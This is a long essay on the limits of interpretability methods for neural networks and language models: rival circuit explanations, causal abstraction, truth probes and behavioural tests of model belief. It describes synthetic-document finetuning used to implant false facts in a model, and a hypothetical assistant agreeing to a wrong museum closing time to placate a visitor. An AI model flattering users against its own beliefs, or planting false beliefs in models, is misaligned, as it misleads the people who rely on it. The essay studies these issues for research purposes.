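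Researchers usually look for such explanations in one of two ways. Some start with a circuit, a part of the network that runs from the inputs to the output, and then work out what its neurons do. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept those that still computed XOR without error. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They accepted an interpretation if it was consistent, meaning that the values they read off the neurons always matched the gates' outputs. Other researchers start with an algorithm and search for groups of neurons that behave like its steps, even when the activations are changed.

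Both searches found many explanations. Starting from circuits, Méloux and colleagues found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543. Starting from algorithms, they tested only two of the 56 XOR formulas they had listed. Both matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

The same neuron can be read as different logic gates, depending on the activation level above which it counts as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two inputs, each either 0 or 1. It is an OR gate if a researcher counts it as "on" above 0.5, and an AND gate if she counts it as "on" above 1.5. Both readings fit the recorded activations, but they make the neuron a step in different algorithms.

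As Méloux and colleagues widened the networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. These counts are probably too low, because the researchers included only circuits that left out at least about 30% of the network.

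However, when Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn many tasks, so they might have fewer explanations for each than a toy network does. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. Researchers have also reached rival explanations without exhaustive searches, proposing different algorithms for networks trained on group multiplication.

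The total also depends on what counts as a conflict. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in where they place the same algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an even smaller example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. The network still works if a researcher removes either A or B alone, so she has three perfect circuits, which are A alone, B alone, and both together.

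Circuit A and circuit B can each be enough to produce a network's behavior. Claims about them conflict only if each is said to be the whole mechanism. Some of the 85 XOR circuits may be related in this way, in which case they show that the network has spare pathways, not that the facts about it are unclear.

In the small example, an experiment can also settle what the whole mechanism is. The researcher gives the network the input 0 and sets A to 1, and the output becomes 1. If B were the whole mechanism, changing A would have made no difference. The same experiment on B rules out A as the whole mechanism, leaving only the explanation that includes both parts. A preference for small circuits would have misled her, since A alone and B alone are both smaller than the right answer, and size gives no reason to choose between them. In this case she knew which parts to change. In a large network,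 where a spare pathway may be active only on some inputs, it can be hard to find an experiment that separates the candidate explanations.

### Causal abstraction in a small example

When Méloux and colleagues started from an algorithm, they used a test from the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple algorithm counts as a correct higher-level description of a complicated system. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the theory in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs show the same relation. The right answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither.

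Let each object be 0 or 1, and call the four objects x₁ to x₄. A natural algorithm has two inner variables:

B₁ = 1 if x₁ = x₂, and 0 otherwise

B₂ = 1 if x₃ = x₄, and 0 otherwise

One algorithm answers "yes" if B₁ = B₂. A rival algorithm counts the ones among the four inputs, without comparing any values, and answers "yes" if the count is even. The two agree on all 16 possible input combinations, so no behavioural test could distinguish them.

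Now take a network with four hidden neurons, which simplifies the one that Geiger and colleagues use:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

y = |h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄|

The network outputs "yes" if y is 0. The researcher needs an alignment map to test whether the network implements the first algorithm. This map pairs states of the network with values of the algorithm's variables. She proposes that B₁ is 1 when h₁ = h₂ and B₂ is 1 when h₃ = h₄.

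She then chooses two inputs, a base and a source. She runs the algorithm on the base but gives B₁ the value it has on the source. She also runs the network on the base but replaces the activations of h₁ and h₂, the neurons paired with B₁, with their activations on the source. If her map is right, the algorithm and the network should give the same answer.

| Run | Input | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | Network | B₁ | B₂ | Algorithm |
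|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | yes | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | yes | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Base with B₁ from the source | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | no | 0 | 1 | no |

The network answered "yes" in both ordinary runs, so correctly predicting "no" after the swap is a real success for the algorithm. A bad map would fail on some swaps. For example, if she had paired B₁ with h₁ alone, the map would fail on swaps from a source that begins 0, 1, because the network stores that difference in h₂.

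Researchers repeat the swap over many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (swaps after which network and algorithm agree) / (all swaps tried)

Trained networks are seldom so tidy. They tend to spread each piece of information over many neurons, and each neuron over many pieces of information. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work on a network trained on the pairs task, in which researchers could find no group of neurons that matched B₁ or B₂. They found a match only after rotating the activations, that is, describing the same list of numbers by a new set of axes. In general, the researcher applies an invertible function φ to the activations h, swaps some of the resulting numbers, and converts the result back:

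z = φ(h), then z′ = z with some entries taken from the source, then h′ = φ⁻¹(z′)

A computer can search for the φ that gives the highest accuracy. Most researchers allow only linear functions. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts, uses a search that ties each of the algorithm's variables to a linear subspace, a small set of directions in the activations.

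### With any map allowed, any algorithm fits

The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any invertible function at all. They proved that there is then always a map on which the network matches any algorithm for its task perfectly, provided that five conditions hold:

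- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem depends mostly on the second and third conditions. Under the second, the activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can compute from them whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. Under the third, some pattern of activations leads to each output, so the map can also make every swap produce the answer that the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues think the conditions are reasonable for current models, and show that the second almost always holds for an untrained language model of the usual design, ignoring rounding. They acknowledge that the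 third can fail in theory. The theorem doesn't apply to the small network in the table, because the pairs 0, 0 and 1, 1 produce identical activations.

The theorem covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network, so it does not show that every network implements every algorithm. If a network solves the pairs task, some map would match it to the rule about even counts, but the theorem gives no reason to say that the network also plays Othello.

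Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps to see how well they worked in practice. On a version of the pairs task, linear maps were much less accurate at the network's third layer than at earlier ones, and a researcher might take this to show where the network makes its comparisons. With nonlinear maps, this difference disappeared, and accuracy was close to perfect at every layer. The most complex map still scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

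In their other main task, the models had to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other name. The researchers used four models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task. With a nonlinear map, however, the algorithm matched all four with 100% accuracy before any training. An untrained model produces noise and has no method for picking the right name, so the map must have supplied the method.

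The complexity of the map is more informative than the score. On the largest model, an eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage of training, including the start. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. Their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own, which began to improve around step 3,000. Training evidently changed how the model stored the information, making the algorithm easier to find.

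The maps failed, for example, on an algorithm for the pairs task that copies the first object into an inner variable and works out the answer from there. No kind of map got this algorithm's accuracy much above 50%, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear maps were not powerful enough. So when a researcher fails to match an algorithm to a network, the reason may be the limits of her search rather than the network.

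The theorem yields a short argument about what a perfect score can establish:

1. If a perfect score on some alignment map were enough for a network to use an algorithm, a network that meets the conditions would use every algorithm for its task that fits inside it.
2. A researcher who claims that a network uses a certain algorithm means to exclude at least some of the others.
3. Therefore, a perfect score on some map or other is not enough to support her claim.

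The probability of finding such a map is the same whether or not the claim is true, so the ratio used earlier to measure evidence is 1.

### Rocks, walls and networks

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had made a similar argument in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of computer that moves through a fixed set of states. For example, an automaton might go through the states A, B, A, B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so over four seconds it goes through four different states, s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄. If we define A as "s₁ or s₃" and B as "s₂ or s₄", the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. John Searle claimed in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure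 as the program. Both were arguing against the idea that having a mind consists in running the right computation, since if rocks and walls run every computation, running one cannot be what gives a person a mind.

The usual reply is that Putnam's definition covers only what the rock actually did, whereas a computer running a program would also have followed the program if its input had been different. The rock fails the requirement Chalmers argued for in the 1990s, under which a system implements a computation only if its parts correspond to the computation's parts and affect one another in the corresponding ways, including in situations that never arise.

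The swap test imposes this kind of requirement, because the researcher divides the system into parts, changes one, and checks the effect. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger argument of the same type as Putnam's. I would add that the theorem doesn't extend to a rock, because a rock doesn't solve the task. It shows that causal requirements on the parts do not help much if a researcher may define the parts however she likes. Behavioural models of belief have the same problem, because anyone who is free to adjust a system's supposed beliefs and desires together can fit almost any record of its choices.

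### Limiting the maps

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. The theorem then no longer applies, and the results for the largest Pythia model suggest that linear maps reflect what the model has learned. Geiger and colleagues say they know of no pretrained language model in which researchers have found a causal variable stored nonlinearly. But they also describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store a symbol's position in the size of a pattern rather than its direction. Linear maps alone would miss this. They can also overstate how well an explanation fits, since Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

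Limiting the maps prevents a researcher from matching everything to everything, but even a strict limit can leave many explanations. Méloux and colleagues matched each step of an algorithm to a set of neurons in the XOR network, without using powerful nonlinear maps, and still found 159 perfect matches.

She could instead allow all maps and weigh accuracy against complexity, favoring algorithms that need simpler maps. Some such weighing seems unavoidable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, which is perfectly accurate and explains nothing. But nobody has a principled way to decide whether five more points of accuracy justify two extra layers in the map. Researchers who use probes argued for years over how complex a probe may be, and according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled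 it. Méloux and colleagues ask why anyone should reject an entirely different explanation merely because it has one more node, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation.

### New inputs and random networks

A map that has only memorised its training examples should fail on new ones. Sutter and colleagues' maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, but when they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. A map that works only for names in its training examples is poor evidence of how a model handles names in general.

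Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm if any map matches the two, since the map gives a researcher perfect control over the network in principle. But they don't think every such match explains the network's success. In their view, an algorithm explains it to the extent that it helps people predict what the network will do on new inputs. Suppose a child passes the pairs task with shapes and faces, and a psychologist concludes that she compares the members of each pair. He should then expect her to pass with arrows that point up and down, if she can tell them apart, and if she fails, he was wrong about what she had learned.

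This test excludes many contrived maps, but the researcher has to decide which inputs count as new cases of the same task. A network might really use an algorithm for a narrow range of inputs and something else outside it. Two algorithms can also generalise equally well. The pairs rule and the even-count rule agree on every string of four zeros and ones, so testing the network on new strings of that kind would never show which rule it uses.

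Comparing the network with a random one instead tests whether the method finds an explanation even in a network known to contain no relevant mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. By the standard analysis of the time, parts of its brain appeared to respond, because the researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the few that would pass by chance. Interpretability methods can produce similar false positives, such as the 100% score on untrained Pythia models.

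As a safeguard, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes applying the same method to many copies of the network with random weights and computing

p = (1 + m) / (1 + n)

where n is the number of random copies and m is the number that score at least as high as the trained network. A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.01.

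One experiment used probes to distinguish positive from negative film reviews based on the activations of BERT, an older language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but never significantly better than probes on random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random copies. A third experiment used the smaller of the two Pythia models that had learned the names task and probed it for the latitude and longitude of places. A probe could already account for about 45% of the variation using the vectors that the model assigns to words before its first layer. After random layers had processed these vectors, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did clearly better than that by the end, so the result there partly reflected what the model had learned.

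BERT may still have information about sentiment or parts of speech despite these results. A random network can pass on information from its input, and a probe can correctly detect it there. Comparing trained and random networks separates what a network has computed from what it received, as the random-weight control did for Othello-GPT, but it doesn't help us choose between explanations that all pass this test.

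A researcher can also reduce the conflict by stating exactly what she is asking. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi et al.) separates three kinds of causal question and illustrates them with models that refuse harmful requests. She might ask whether certain activations go together with refusal, whether changing them changes how often the model refuses, or whether a particular change would have made the model refuse a specific request that it granted. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the next. For example, a probe might predict refusal because an earlier part of the network causes both the refusal and the activations that the probe reads.

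By this standard, a perfect swap score shows what the network outputs when someone edits its activations in a particular way. Two researchers with different maps can both be right about that. They disagree only if each also claims that her algorithm is the one the network uses when nobody is editing it. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting all the explanations that the available experiments cannot distinguish, which would at least stop a researcher from presenting one of 45,543 interpretations as the only one.

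### What could justify a restriction

A researcher who allows only linear maps assumes something about how networks store information. If she finds no match, the network may not use the algorithm, or it may store the algorithm's variables in some other form. Duhem's problem arises again here, as it does with any restriction on the maps. A researcher who pairs each variable with its own group of neurons, for example, assumes that the network stores the variables in separate groups. Some definitions now state explicitly that the result depends on which maps are allowed. In *Parasite Features* (2026), an algorithm counts as an abstraction of a network only relative to a stated family of maps.

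The restriction is therefore a theoretical commitment, but researchers can have better or worse reasons for it. One reason is that each layer of a network typically begins by forming weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can use linearly stored information directly. Geiger and colleagues consider the restriction a decent rule of thumb, and suggest that a match is more likely to hold on new inputs if the map follows how the system works.

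Another reason to use linear maps is that they may help researchers predict a model's behaviour. Geiger and colleagues describe a study in which researchers used only linear maps to locate a model's variables, and could then predict its behaviour on variants of a task that might defeat other methods. For example, the task might ask whether a price falls between two numbers, with the price in Canadian dollars or in Turkish lira. If linear maps keep leading to successful predictions like these, researchers will have a reason to use them that does not depend on liking the explanations they produce.

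Sutter and colleagues worry that this is circular, since a method that assumes linear storage cannot also show that storage is linear. They suggest comparing several families of maps on the same network, as they did with Pythia. In that case they lean towards the linear hypothesis, because the accuracy of linear maps follows the model's performance, but they admit that they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. The method is less circular than it looks, however, because although the researcher assumes linear storage when she fits the map, whether the map then works on new names, or on prices in lira, depends on the network.

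*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers are free to choose which questions an explanation should answer, which explanations are admissible and how to measure error, but that once they have chosen, which explanations do best is a fact about the network rather than a matter of opinion. A researcher could still rig the choice, for example by admitting only her favourite explanation and one feeble rival, so the paper proposes that researchers report the list of admissible explanations for readers to judge. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction on admissible explanations to differ between brains and artificial networks and from task to task. That seems likely, and if so, a justification that holds for one network has to be checked again for the next.

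### Using an explanation without believing it

A researcher may not need to know which of several explanations is true. Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true. On this view, which he called constructive empiricism, a physicist can accept a theory of electrons and build her research on it without believing that electrons exist.

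Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar option for neural networks. An engineer could use one interpretation of the XOR network to predict and control it without believing that it describes the network's own algorithm. They also mention a dispute about explanations found by swapping activations. Critics objected that swapping can turn on pathways that are normally inactive, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that people could still use the explanation to predict and manipulate the model. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is resolved once each side states what it wants to use an explanation for.

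Van Fraassen's position has to be adapted for neural networks. He was concerned with things too small or too remote for people to observe, whereas researchers can read every activation in a network but can't tell from them which description of the activations is right. In an adapted version, researchers would believe what an explanation implies about the results of experiments and suspend judgement on whether the network uses the algorithm it describes.

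This commits the engineer to more than it might seem, because an empirically adequate theory is right about all observable events, including those that nobody has checked. The map that Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names was not empirically adequate, because it failed on other names. She still needs evidence from new inputs and from comparison with random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* requires such comparisons for that reason, even though it favours judging explanations by their use. She can skip only the choice between explanations that would agree on every experiment.

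She also has to be sure that the explanations predict the same results in the experiments that matter to her. Suppose she monitors only A in the network with two copying parts, and assumes that the output can't be 1 while A is 0. This works as long as A and B copy the same input. If further training changes B alone, the output can be 1 while A is still 0. Until then, "A is the mechanism" and "A and B are both parts of it" had predicted the same result for every ordinary run.

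Suspending judgement is harder when an explanation describes what a model knows or believes. A reader who is told that a model knew its answer was wrong will normally take this as a fact about the model. A researcher who means only that the description predicts the model's outputs should say so.

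## What "the model believes it" asserts under each method

Some philosophers hold that a description of someone's beliefs is true if it predicts their behavior perfectly. If the best way to predict what the museum's assistant will do is to treat it as believing that the museum closes at six, then on their view it does believe this, whatever is going on inside it. Other philosophers hold that a system could behave exactly like a believer and have no beliefs. So two researchers who write "the model believes it" about the same transcripts may be making claims of different strength.

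### Three theories of belief

The view that successful prediction is enough is called interpretationism. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, names Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson as prominent defenders. On this view, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. Robert Stalnaker's version, in *Inquiry* (1984), defines belief and desire in terms of each other. Believing P means being disposed to do things that would usually satisfy your desires if P and your other beliefs were true. Desiring P means being disposed to do things that would usually make P true if your beliefs were correct. So an observer has to work out both together. A man who leaves home with an umbrella to stay dry probably believes it will rain, but a man who is taking his umbrella to be mended may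 not.

At least two combinations of belief and desire fit the assistant's agreement that the museum closes at five. It may have believed this and wanted to inform the visitor, or it may have believed the museum closes at six and wanted to placate the visitor. An interpretationist chooses whichever combination better predicts everything else the assistant does.

A dispositionalist says more simply that an agent believes P if it is disposed to behave as if P. This doesn't require the agent's attitudes to make sense as a whole. A disposition can also exist without showing, just as a wrapped glass is still fragile even though the wrapping keeps it from breaking. So the assistant might have been disposed to say "six" even while it wrote "five", if the visitor's insistence kept that disposition from showing. But it was also disposed to say "five" to a visitor who kept insisting. The dispositionalist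 has to decide which circumstances reveal a belief and which interfere with it, and can't do so from the transcripts alone.

For a representationalist, such as Jerry Fodor or Fred Dretske, a system believes P only if it has an internal state that represents P and plays the right causal role. Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) describes an imaginary machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table of all possible conversations. If the assistant and this machine gave the same replies in every possible conversation, an interpretationist who considers only behaviour would have to credit both with the same beliefs. A representationalist could say that the machine has none, because it has no internal state that represents, say, the closing time and affects its various replies.

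Chalmers also distinguishes dispositional beliefs from occurrent ones. A dispositional belief is one a person has even while asleep, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and an occurrent belief is an active judgement. He suggests that a network would store dispositional beliefs in its weights and occurrent beliefs in its activations. The museum assistant doesn't quite fit this division, because it got the closing time from a document in its prompt. Its weights contain nothing about this museum's hours, so any dispositional belief it has about them lasts only as long as the document stays in the conversation. The technician's fresh sessions are evidence about what the assistant is disposed to say when it has the document, and her probe is evidence about what was active at one moment.

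### Lewis on defining a term by its role

David Lewis offered a way to say what a word like "belief" means without first deciding what beliefs are made of. In "Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications" (1972), he imagines a detective telling the people in a country house how a murder happened. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill the victim, that X had once been the victim's business partner, and so on, without knowing who any of them is. The story gives "X" a meaning, because X is whoever did the things the story attributes to X. If the listeners later find that Plum, Peacock and Mustard fit the story, they have learned who X, Y and Z are.

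Lewis treated the terms of a scientific theory, and of everyday psychology, in the same way. Take a very short theory of mind: evidence causes beliefs, beliefs combine to produce further beliefs, and beliefs together with desires cause actions. Write this theory as T(belief, desire), then replace the two terms with variables:

There are kinds of state x and y such that T(x, y).

"Belief" then refers to whatever x makes this sentence true. The theory doesn't have to be exactly right, since Lewis allowed a term to refer to whatever comes close enough to fitting the theory. And x can be one thing in a person and another in a network.

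Lewis also asked how to find a particular person's beliefs, and Chalmers contrasts his answer with Davidson's. Davidson's interpreter may use only the person's behaviour, while Lewis's starts from all the facts about the person as a physical system and works out their beliefs, desires and meanings. Nobody has all those facts about a person, but the technician comes close to having them for her assistant, since she can copy its weights and record every activation.

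On Lewis's account, a researcher who varies prompts and one who trains probes mean the same thing by "believes" if they have the same theory T in mind and are investigating different parts of the role T describes. If one requires only that a belief produce certain answers, and the other only that it correlate with truth, they have defined two different terms with the same name.

### What would make the claim true

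Each method of gathering evidence suggests a condition under which "the model believes p" would be true. The table gives a plain version of each condition and the result for the museum assistant when it agreed to five.

| Method | "The model believes p" is true if | The researcher chooses | Museum assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions | it answers and acts as if p in most of a stated set of contexts | the contexts, and how many are "most" | six, in fresh sessions |
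| One-number model | a single number predicts its answers to many kinds of question about p, and that number is high | how the number may relate to the answers | not tested |
| Self-report | it says that p when asked for its honest view | the wording and the moment | five |
| Written reasoning | its reasoning concludes that p, and its answer depends on that step | which sentences count as concluding | neither |
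| Probe | its activations for p fall on the "true" side of the probe's boundary | the layer and the training examples | both |
| Internal intervention | it has a state that carries p, and altering that state changes its answers as a change of mind would | which changes to expect | not tested |

The first condition is close to dispositionalism, the second to interpretationism, and the last to representationalism. The probe's condition doesn't match any of the three. It can be written as

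w · h(p) + b > 0

where h(p) is the list of activations when the model reads p, and w and b are the weights and the constant that the probe learned. The condition concerns the activations alone and leaves out what the model does with them. Goldstein and Levinstein accordingly treat a successful probe as evidence that activations carry information, which on Dretske's strict definition means that p is certain given the state and suitable background conditions. Smoke carries information about fire in this sense, and smoke has no beliefs.

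A researcher can treat these conditions as definitions of belief or as evidence of a state that plays the role of belief. If the technician treats the probe's condition as a definition, the assistant believed both that the museum closes at five and that it closes at six, and she can't reject that result for being odd. If she treats it as evidence, she can ask whether the probe was wrong. She needs to treat it as evidence because she wants to know what the assistant will tell the next visitor.

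### Truth probes and negated sentences

To judge whether a probe was wrong, she needs a description of the role. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein (2024) proposed four conditions for an internal representation to count as a belief, which Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarise as follows:

- Accuracy: the representation is mostly correct on subjects where one would expect the system to have true beliefs.
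- Coherence: the system's representations fit together logically, so that treating a statement as true goes with treating its denial as false.
- Uniformity: the same kind of representation occurs across different subjects.
- Use: the representation helps to produce the system's output.

In Lewis's terms, the list is a small theory of belief, and the researcher looks for whatever in the network satisfies it. The technician's probe fails the coherence condition for closing times. The two high scores suggest that the probe had not found the assistant's belief about closing times, rather than that the assistant had two incompatible beliefs. A single failure isn't conclusive, since people sometimes hold inconsistent beliefs too.

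Early truth probes had problems with accuracy and uniformity. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on the activations for true and false statements, all of them affirmative. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the approach on negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", and found that the probes did not generalize to them, so the probes had not learned to detect truth in general.

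Later work suggests an explanation. Bürger and colleagues propose that models represent truth along two directions, a general one, g, and one whose sign depends on whether the sentence is negated, r. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let q be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. In a simple version, the part of the activations that has to do with truth is

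τ · g + τ · q · r

On affirmative sentences q is always +1, so a probe trained only on those may learn the combined direction g + r. Its scores will then vary with truth as follows:

affirmative sentences: τ · |g + r|²

negated sentences: τ · (|g|² − |r|²)

If r is longer than g, the probe gives false negated sentences higher scores than true ones. If r and g are equally long, it doesn't separate them. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated sentences can learn g instead. Linear probes for disc colour in Othello also failed because of a product of two signs. In both cases, the researchers' choice of examples or labels determined what a probe could find.

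Friedman and Duede report that these later results answer many of the early worries. Marks and Tegmark argued in 2024 that large enough models represent truth along a clear linear structure that holds across datasets. They also argued that changing the activations can make a model treat a true statement as false, or the reverse. Friedman and Duede count this as support for accuracy and uniformity, but they see no consensus that models have beliefs, partly because the evidence on use is unclear. They also find it strange that a believer would have a whole direction for truth but need it only for some sentences. This objection seems weaker, because none of the four conditions specifies how many directions a belief may occupy.

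A probe can pass a test on negated sentences and still detect the wrong property. Friedman and Duede point out that "true" overlaps heavily with "reasonable" and "widely believed by experts" in any ordinary set of examples. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 training statements are true but not widely believed, or widely believed but not true. A probe that detects what is widely believed would then score 99%, which would satisfy most researchers. The museum's two closing times could reflect the same problem. Five and six are both plausible hours for a museum to close, so a probe that detects plausibility would give both high scores.

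Testing the probe on popular misconceptions is not enough to show whether it detects what the model believes or what people in general believe. The model may share a misconception, and a probe that correctly detects the model's beliefs should then label the misconception "true". To separate the two, a researcher needs statements on which the model's beliefs differ from most people's, and evidence other than the probe that they differ.

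### One number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder's September 2026 experiment used no probes. It assumed that a hidden degree of belief, z, lay behind 16 outputs: three probability estimates and 13 yes-or-no decisions. Besides the kidney patients, the cases included games of Werewolf, in which a player might secretly be a werewolf, and social-science experiments in which one condition might produce a higher average than the other.

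Twelve of the decisions came in matching groups. In one version, the model had to act if the probability was at least a stated threshold. In another, it could accept a bet that gained r points if the event happened and lost one point if it did not. On average the bet gains z · r points and loses 1 − z, so someone who cares only about the average should accept it when

z · r ≥ 1 − z, that is, when z ≥ 1/(r + 1)

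A bet that gains two points is therefore equivalent to a threshold of one third. The last version stated that missing a real case was r times as bad as a false alarm, which implies the same threshold.

Smolin and Wilder tied z to the probability that the model reported when they asked for a number. They supposed that the reported number varies around z at random, with z as its average:

reported probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

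The Beta distribution covers numbers between 0 and 1, and a larger φ keeps the reports closer to z. Each decision is modeled with the logistic formula given earlier, constrained so that a higher z makes "yes" more probable.

They needed such requirements because, as they warn, a single number can encode any behaviour if its relation to the outputs is unrestricted. For example, one could write a model's 13 decisions as the binary digits of a number, such as 0.1011001110100, and say that the model answers question 5 by looking up the fifth digit. This "belief" would fit every possible set of answers. The requirement that "yes" become more probable as z rises rules it out. If the answers contained no randomness, each would change from "no" to "yes" at its own value of z, so the 13 decisions could form at most 14 of the 8,192 possible patterns. A model whose answers stay close to so few patterns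 has passed a test it could easily have failed. Unrestricted alignment maps raise a similar problem, but here decision theory supplies a reason for the restriction, since an agent that prefers one action when p is true and another when p is false should favour the first more strongly as it becomes more confident of p.

In highly capable models, z estimated from one kind of answer accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the other kind. The strongest models also passed a harder test, in which Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two domains and two ways of posing the decision, then used it to predict decisions posed the third way in the third domain. For the best models, the reported probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive success of all the other answers combined. More flexible versions of the formula, including one with two hidden numbers, predicted no better, which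 makes it less likely that the restrictions were hiding a very different pattern.

In weaker models, the relation between z and the answers was noisy, and the answers also depended on how a decision was posed. These models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model may still have degrees of belief, but not hold them as probabilities. This reading is generous, because if researchers may fit a separate threshold for each way of posing a decision, a model can contradict itself between them and still count as having beliefs. Passing the stricter test, which uses the same constants for all of them, is better evidence of belief, and the weaker models did considerably worse on it.

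Even for the best models, the number might not be the model's own opinion. A model that predicted what a competent doctor would think of each patient, and answered accordingly, would also give 16 answers that a single number could predict. The "widely believed" problem therefore affects behavioural tests as well as probes. An interpretationist could reply that a system has an opinion if it bets, diagnoses and votes in line with it. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

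They also tested how much a belief depends on the conversation it appears in. Two models each wrote five pieces of reasoning about the same case, and the researchers asked for a probability five times from the end of each piece. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. The museum's technician should therefore not rely on fresh sessions. She could make several copies of the disputed conversation up to the point where the assistant agreed. In separate copies, she could ask the assistant when a visitor should leave, whether there is time for a tour at half past five, and what odds it would accept on the doors being open at a quarter to six.

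### Facts that researchers have implanted

Researchers can find statements on which a model's beliefs differ from common opinion by creating the difference themselves. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models believe false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, and compared the results of different tests. Their three methods were putting a persuasive description of the fact in the prompt, editing the parts of the network associated with it, and synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model further on tens of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, in which the fact is true. Most of the tests used Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false facts of varying plausibility.

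They tested whether the model used the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens get. They also tested whether the model stuck to the fact when challenged. In some trials a second model argued against it for four turns. In others they told the model in the prompt that its training had included something false and that it should answer according to what it actually believed.

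For the internal tests, they trained a standard truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted facts. They then trained a stricter, adversarial probe on a smaller model that had received 20 false and 20 true implanted facts. This probe's training examples included some of the false implanted facts, and the researchers tested whether it could detect others it had not seen. Editing the network performed poorly throughout. The other two methods gave roughly the following results.

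| Implanted fact | Used in related tasks | Survives challenge | Standard probe labels it true | Adversarial probe fails to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described in the prompt, not absurd | yes | often not | mostly yes | mostly no |
| Trained on documents: a recent event the model had no data on | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Trained on documents: a subtle technical error | yes | mostly yes | mostly yes | mostly no |
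| Trained on documents: an absurdity, such as gravity obeying an inverse cube law | less often | often not | less often | no |

The facts in the first row pass one behavioural test and one internal test, and fail the other test of each kind. Behavioural and internal evidence can therefore each be used to support or deny the claim that the model believes what its prompt describes, so the disagreement isn't simply between behaviour and internals.

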